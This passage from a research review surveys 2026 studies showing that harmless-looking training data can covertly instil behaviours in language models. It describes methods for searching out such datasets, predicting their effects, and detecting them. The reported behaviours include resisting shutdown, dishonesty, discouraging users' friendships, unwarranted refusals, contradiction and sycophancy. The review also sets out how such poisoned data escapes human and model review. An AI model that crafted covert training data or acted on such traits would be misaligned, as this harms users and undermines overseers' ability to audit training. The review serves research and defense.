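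- **Elicitation.** After training on the dataset, the model shows the behaviour more often than the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the untrained rate.
- **Naturalness.** The dataset reads like ordinary post-training data, according to a language model that compares datasets in pairs.
- **Surprisingness.** Other language models read the dataset and fail to predict the behaviour.

The search used four methods. One repeatedly altered written descriptions of datasets and kept those that scored best. Another trained a model by reinforcement learning to rewrite answers to questions from Stack Exchange, rewarding each rewrite for its estimated contribution to the behaviour. The third was phantom transfer, and the fourth selected examples from an existing dataset without changing their wording.

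The methods produced 9,119 candidate datasets, all tested on a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. A stronger judge, not used in the search, confirmed the effect in 6,575 of them. The other two criteria had no cutoff, so the collection also contains datasets that look odd or have predictable effects. About 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five other Qwen and Llama models that Ye and colleagues tried. The share was 53% among datasets whose effect none of three language models had predicted.

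Training on one of these hard-to-predict datasets makes the model act distressed when a user is hostile. The first question in the dataset is about keeping plants alive in a dark apartment, and the answer recommends a snake plant. Other questions are about dealing with a lazy coworker, cooking pasta with chickpeas and pesto, planning a solo trip to Japan and organizing a closet without folding clothes. The answers are friendly and practical, and nobody in these examples is upset. When a user told the trained model that it was astonishingly bad at its one job, it apologized repeatedly for its poor performance, the user's frustration and not being a great fit for the role.

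The effect was small. Only 11 of the model's 80 replies to hostile users showed signs of distress, and the average score was 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1, so training can't have raised the average by more than 0.059. It is unclear why advice about houseplants and closets would have this effect.

Twenty-one machine-learning researchers tried to predict the effects of 64 datasets by choosing from the eight behaviours. Many datasets caused several behaviours, and Ye and colleagues accepted any of them as correct, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. Much of the model's score came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused. But the model still did much better when only the intended behaviour counted, scoring 57% against 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for random guessing.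 People therefore seem to be poor judges of this kind of data even when they know something is wrong with it and have a list of possibilities.

### Predicting the effect before training

Instead of reading the data, a developer can examine how a model processes it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, had an untrained copy of the model read each example and recorded its activations at the last token. Averaging these over the dataset gives a vector $h$ for each layer. While the model answers test questions, the method adds a multiple of $h$ to its normal activations $a$:

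$$\tilde a = a + \alpha h$$

The predicted effect of training is the share of answers that show the trait. Making this prediction took about 450 seconds of computing for Qwen3-14B, while training took 1,700 to 2,500 seconds.

The researchers tested it on datasets that looked harmless but came from the same kind of process as phantom transfer.

| Favourite | Before training (%) | Predicted (%) | After training (%) |
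|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two predictions are good. The third is in the right direction but would have led a developer to expect a mild preference instead of a near-total one. The fourth is completely wrong. Training on unrelated control data also reduced the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the method apparently missed a general effect of fine-tuning.

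Wang and colleagues also tested Alpaca instructions with no safety-related content. Training on them raised the share of unsafe replies from 40.75% to 44.85%, while the method predicted 52.10%. That prediction used $\alpha = 2$, the setting that gave the highest result, but $\alpha = 1$ would have given 46.90%, which is closer to the measured rate. For a second set of Alpaca instructions, which did discuss safety, subtracting the vector raised the unsafe rate as much as adding it. Some of the predicted rise may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to the data.

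The method needs a list of traits to test for, so it can't flag an effect that nobody has thought of. Each biased dataset also consisted entirely of harmful examples. In a real mixture, such examples might be a small minority, and averaging could hide them.

### Effects that depend on earlier training

A dataset's effect can also depend on what the model learned before. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 documents about a fictional character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They mixed these with general web text and trained a model on the mixture as in pretraining, which hardly changed the model's behaviour. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style, and it began to urge users to let their friendships fade.

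They did this with three characters and two models. The second behaviour appeared in 23 to 93% of replies after both the documents and the fine-tuning, but never after only one of them. When they fine-tuned on a similar style or preference that the documents had not linked to the character, it appeared in at most 10% of replies.

The links can also form a chain. The researchers added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of replies, although no document mentioned both that style and whisky. An auditor who read every document and fine-tuning example separately would have no obvious reason to expect this. Training the model in advance not to discourage friendships prevented that behaviour, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew about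 the link.

The documents made these links unusually easy to learn. The instructions for writing the character descriptions presented each pair of behaviours as an established fact. For another character, who loves owls and acacia trees, they specified that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. Real web text is rarely so explicit, but it contains a lot about how ChatGPT and Claude behave, and GLM 5.2 changed its style when a prompt identified it as Claude. Old replies with ChatGPT's stock phrases might similarly bring out other behaviour that a base model associates with ChatGPT, even if the replies don't contain that behaviour. None of these experiments tested this.

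### Evidence from real training data

All of this shows what can happen when researchers design a dataset or search for one. It doesn't show how often ordinary recycled data has such effects. One of the methods that Ye and colleagues used comes closer, because it started from about 50,000 examples in the Tülu 3 SFT mixture. They measured how much more likely each reply $y$ to prompt $x$ became when a system prompt $z$ told the model to have the unwanted trait:

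$$s = \frac{\log p(y \mid z, x) - \log p(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the reply. If the system prompt raises the log-probability of a 100-token reply from −80 to −75, the score is 0.05. They kept the 150 highest-scoring examples for each of the eight behaviours, and four of the eight sets increased the intended behaviour. Some of these examples were shortened, but none were written or reworded for the purpose.

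These sets contain only 0.3% of the examples, chosen for their effect, so the result is weak evidence about the mixture as a whole. The test was also too lenient, since Ye and colleagues later found that models trained on ordinary data could pass it for some behaviours. For a follow-up collection, they required a model trained on each dataset to score well above 40 models trained on random Tülu 3 examples. When they retrained on 540 datasets that had met this stricter standard, only 66% met it again. A developer who sees a small change after adding an old dataset should therefore compare that change with the effect of adding the same amount of other data, and repeat the run.

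Ye and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic found, after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, that a dataset of business skills had unexpectedly made the model more dishonest.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from an ordinary training mixture. A model can learn to associate an accidental feature of one dataset's prompts with that dataset's style of reply. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggered a reply that contradicted the user.

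Murray and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such failures. It combines features of Tülu 3's training prompts into new prompts, has a language model grade the replies, then favours the features that led to the worst ones. For Tülu 3 itself, 85% of the final prompts produced an unwarranted contradiction, and 97% an unwarranted refusal. Ordinary users would see far fewer failures, because these prompts came from a deliberate search. The researchers traced many of the failures to simple patterns in the SFT data and used ablations to check that the patterns were the cause. Each example can look reasonable by itself, since the problem is a correlation across the dataset. Kim and Kim's polite greeting caused over-refusal in much the same way.

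Comparing large groups of replies is more promising than reading them individually. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared the preferred and rejected replies in Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were significantly more common in the preferred replies. Before any model was trained on the data, these features suggested that it would teach several unwanted habits, including excessive formatting and sycophancy. A model trained on the data also became easier to trick into unsafe replies than it had been after supervised fine-tuning.

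Bhalla and colleagues then tested ways to stop a model from learning such traits. They planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. One method was to request the unwanted trait in the training prompts and omit the request when the model is in use. The model then ties the trait to the request, as with LLaVA-1.5's request for a single word. This reduced the traits fairly consistently, as did adjusting the model's activations or the reward. Filtering out the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable when the trait was spread across the whole reply.
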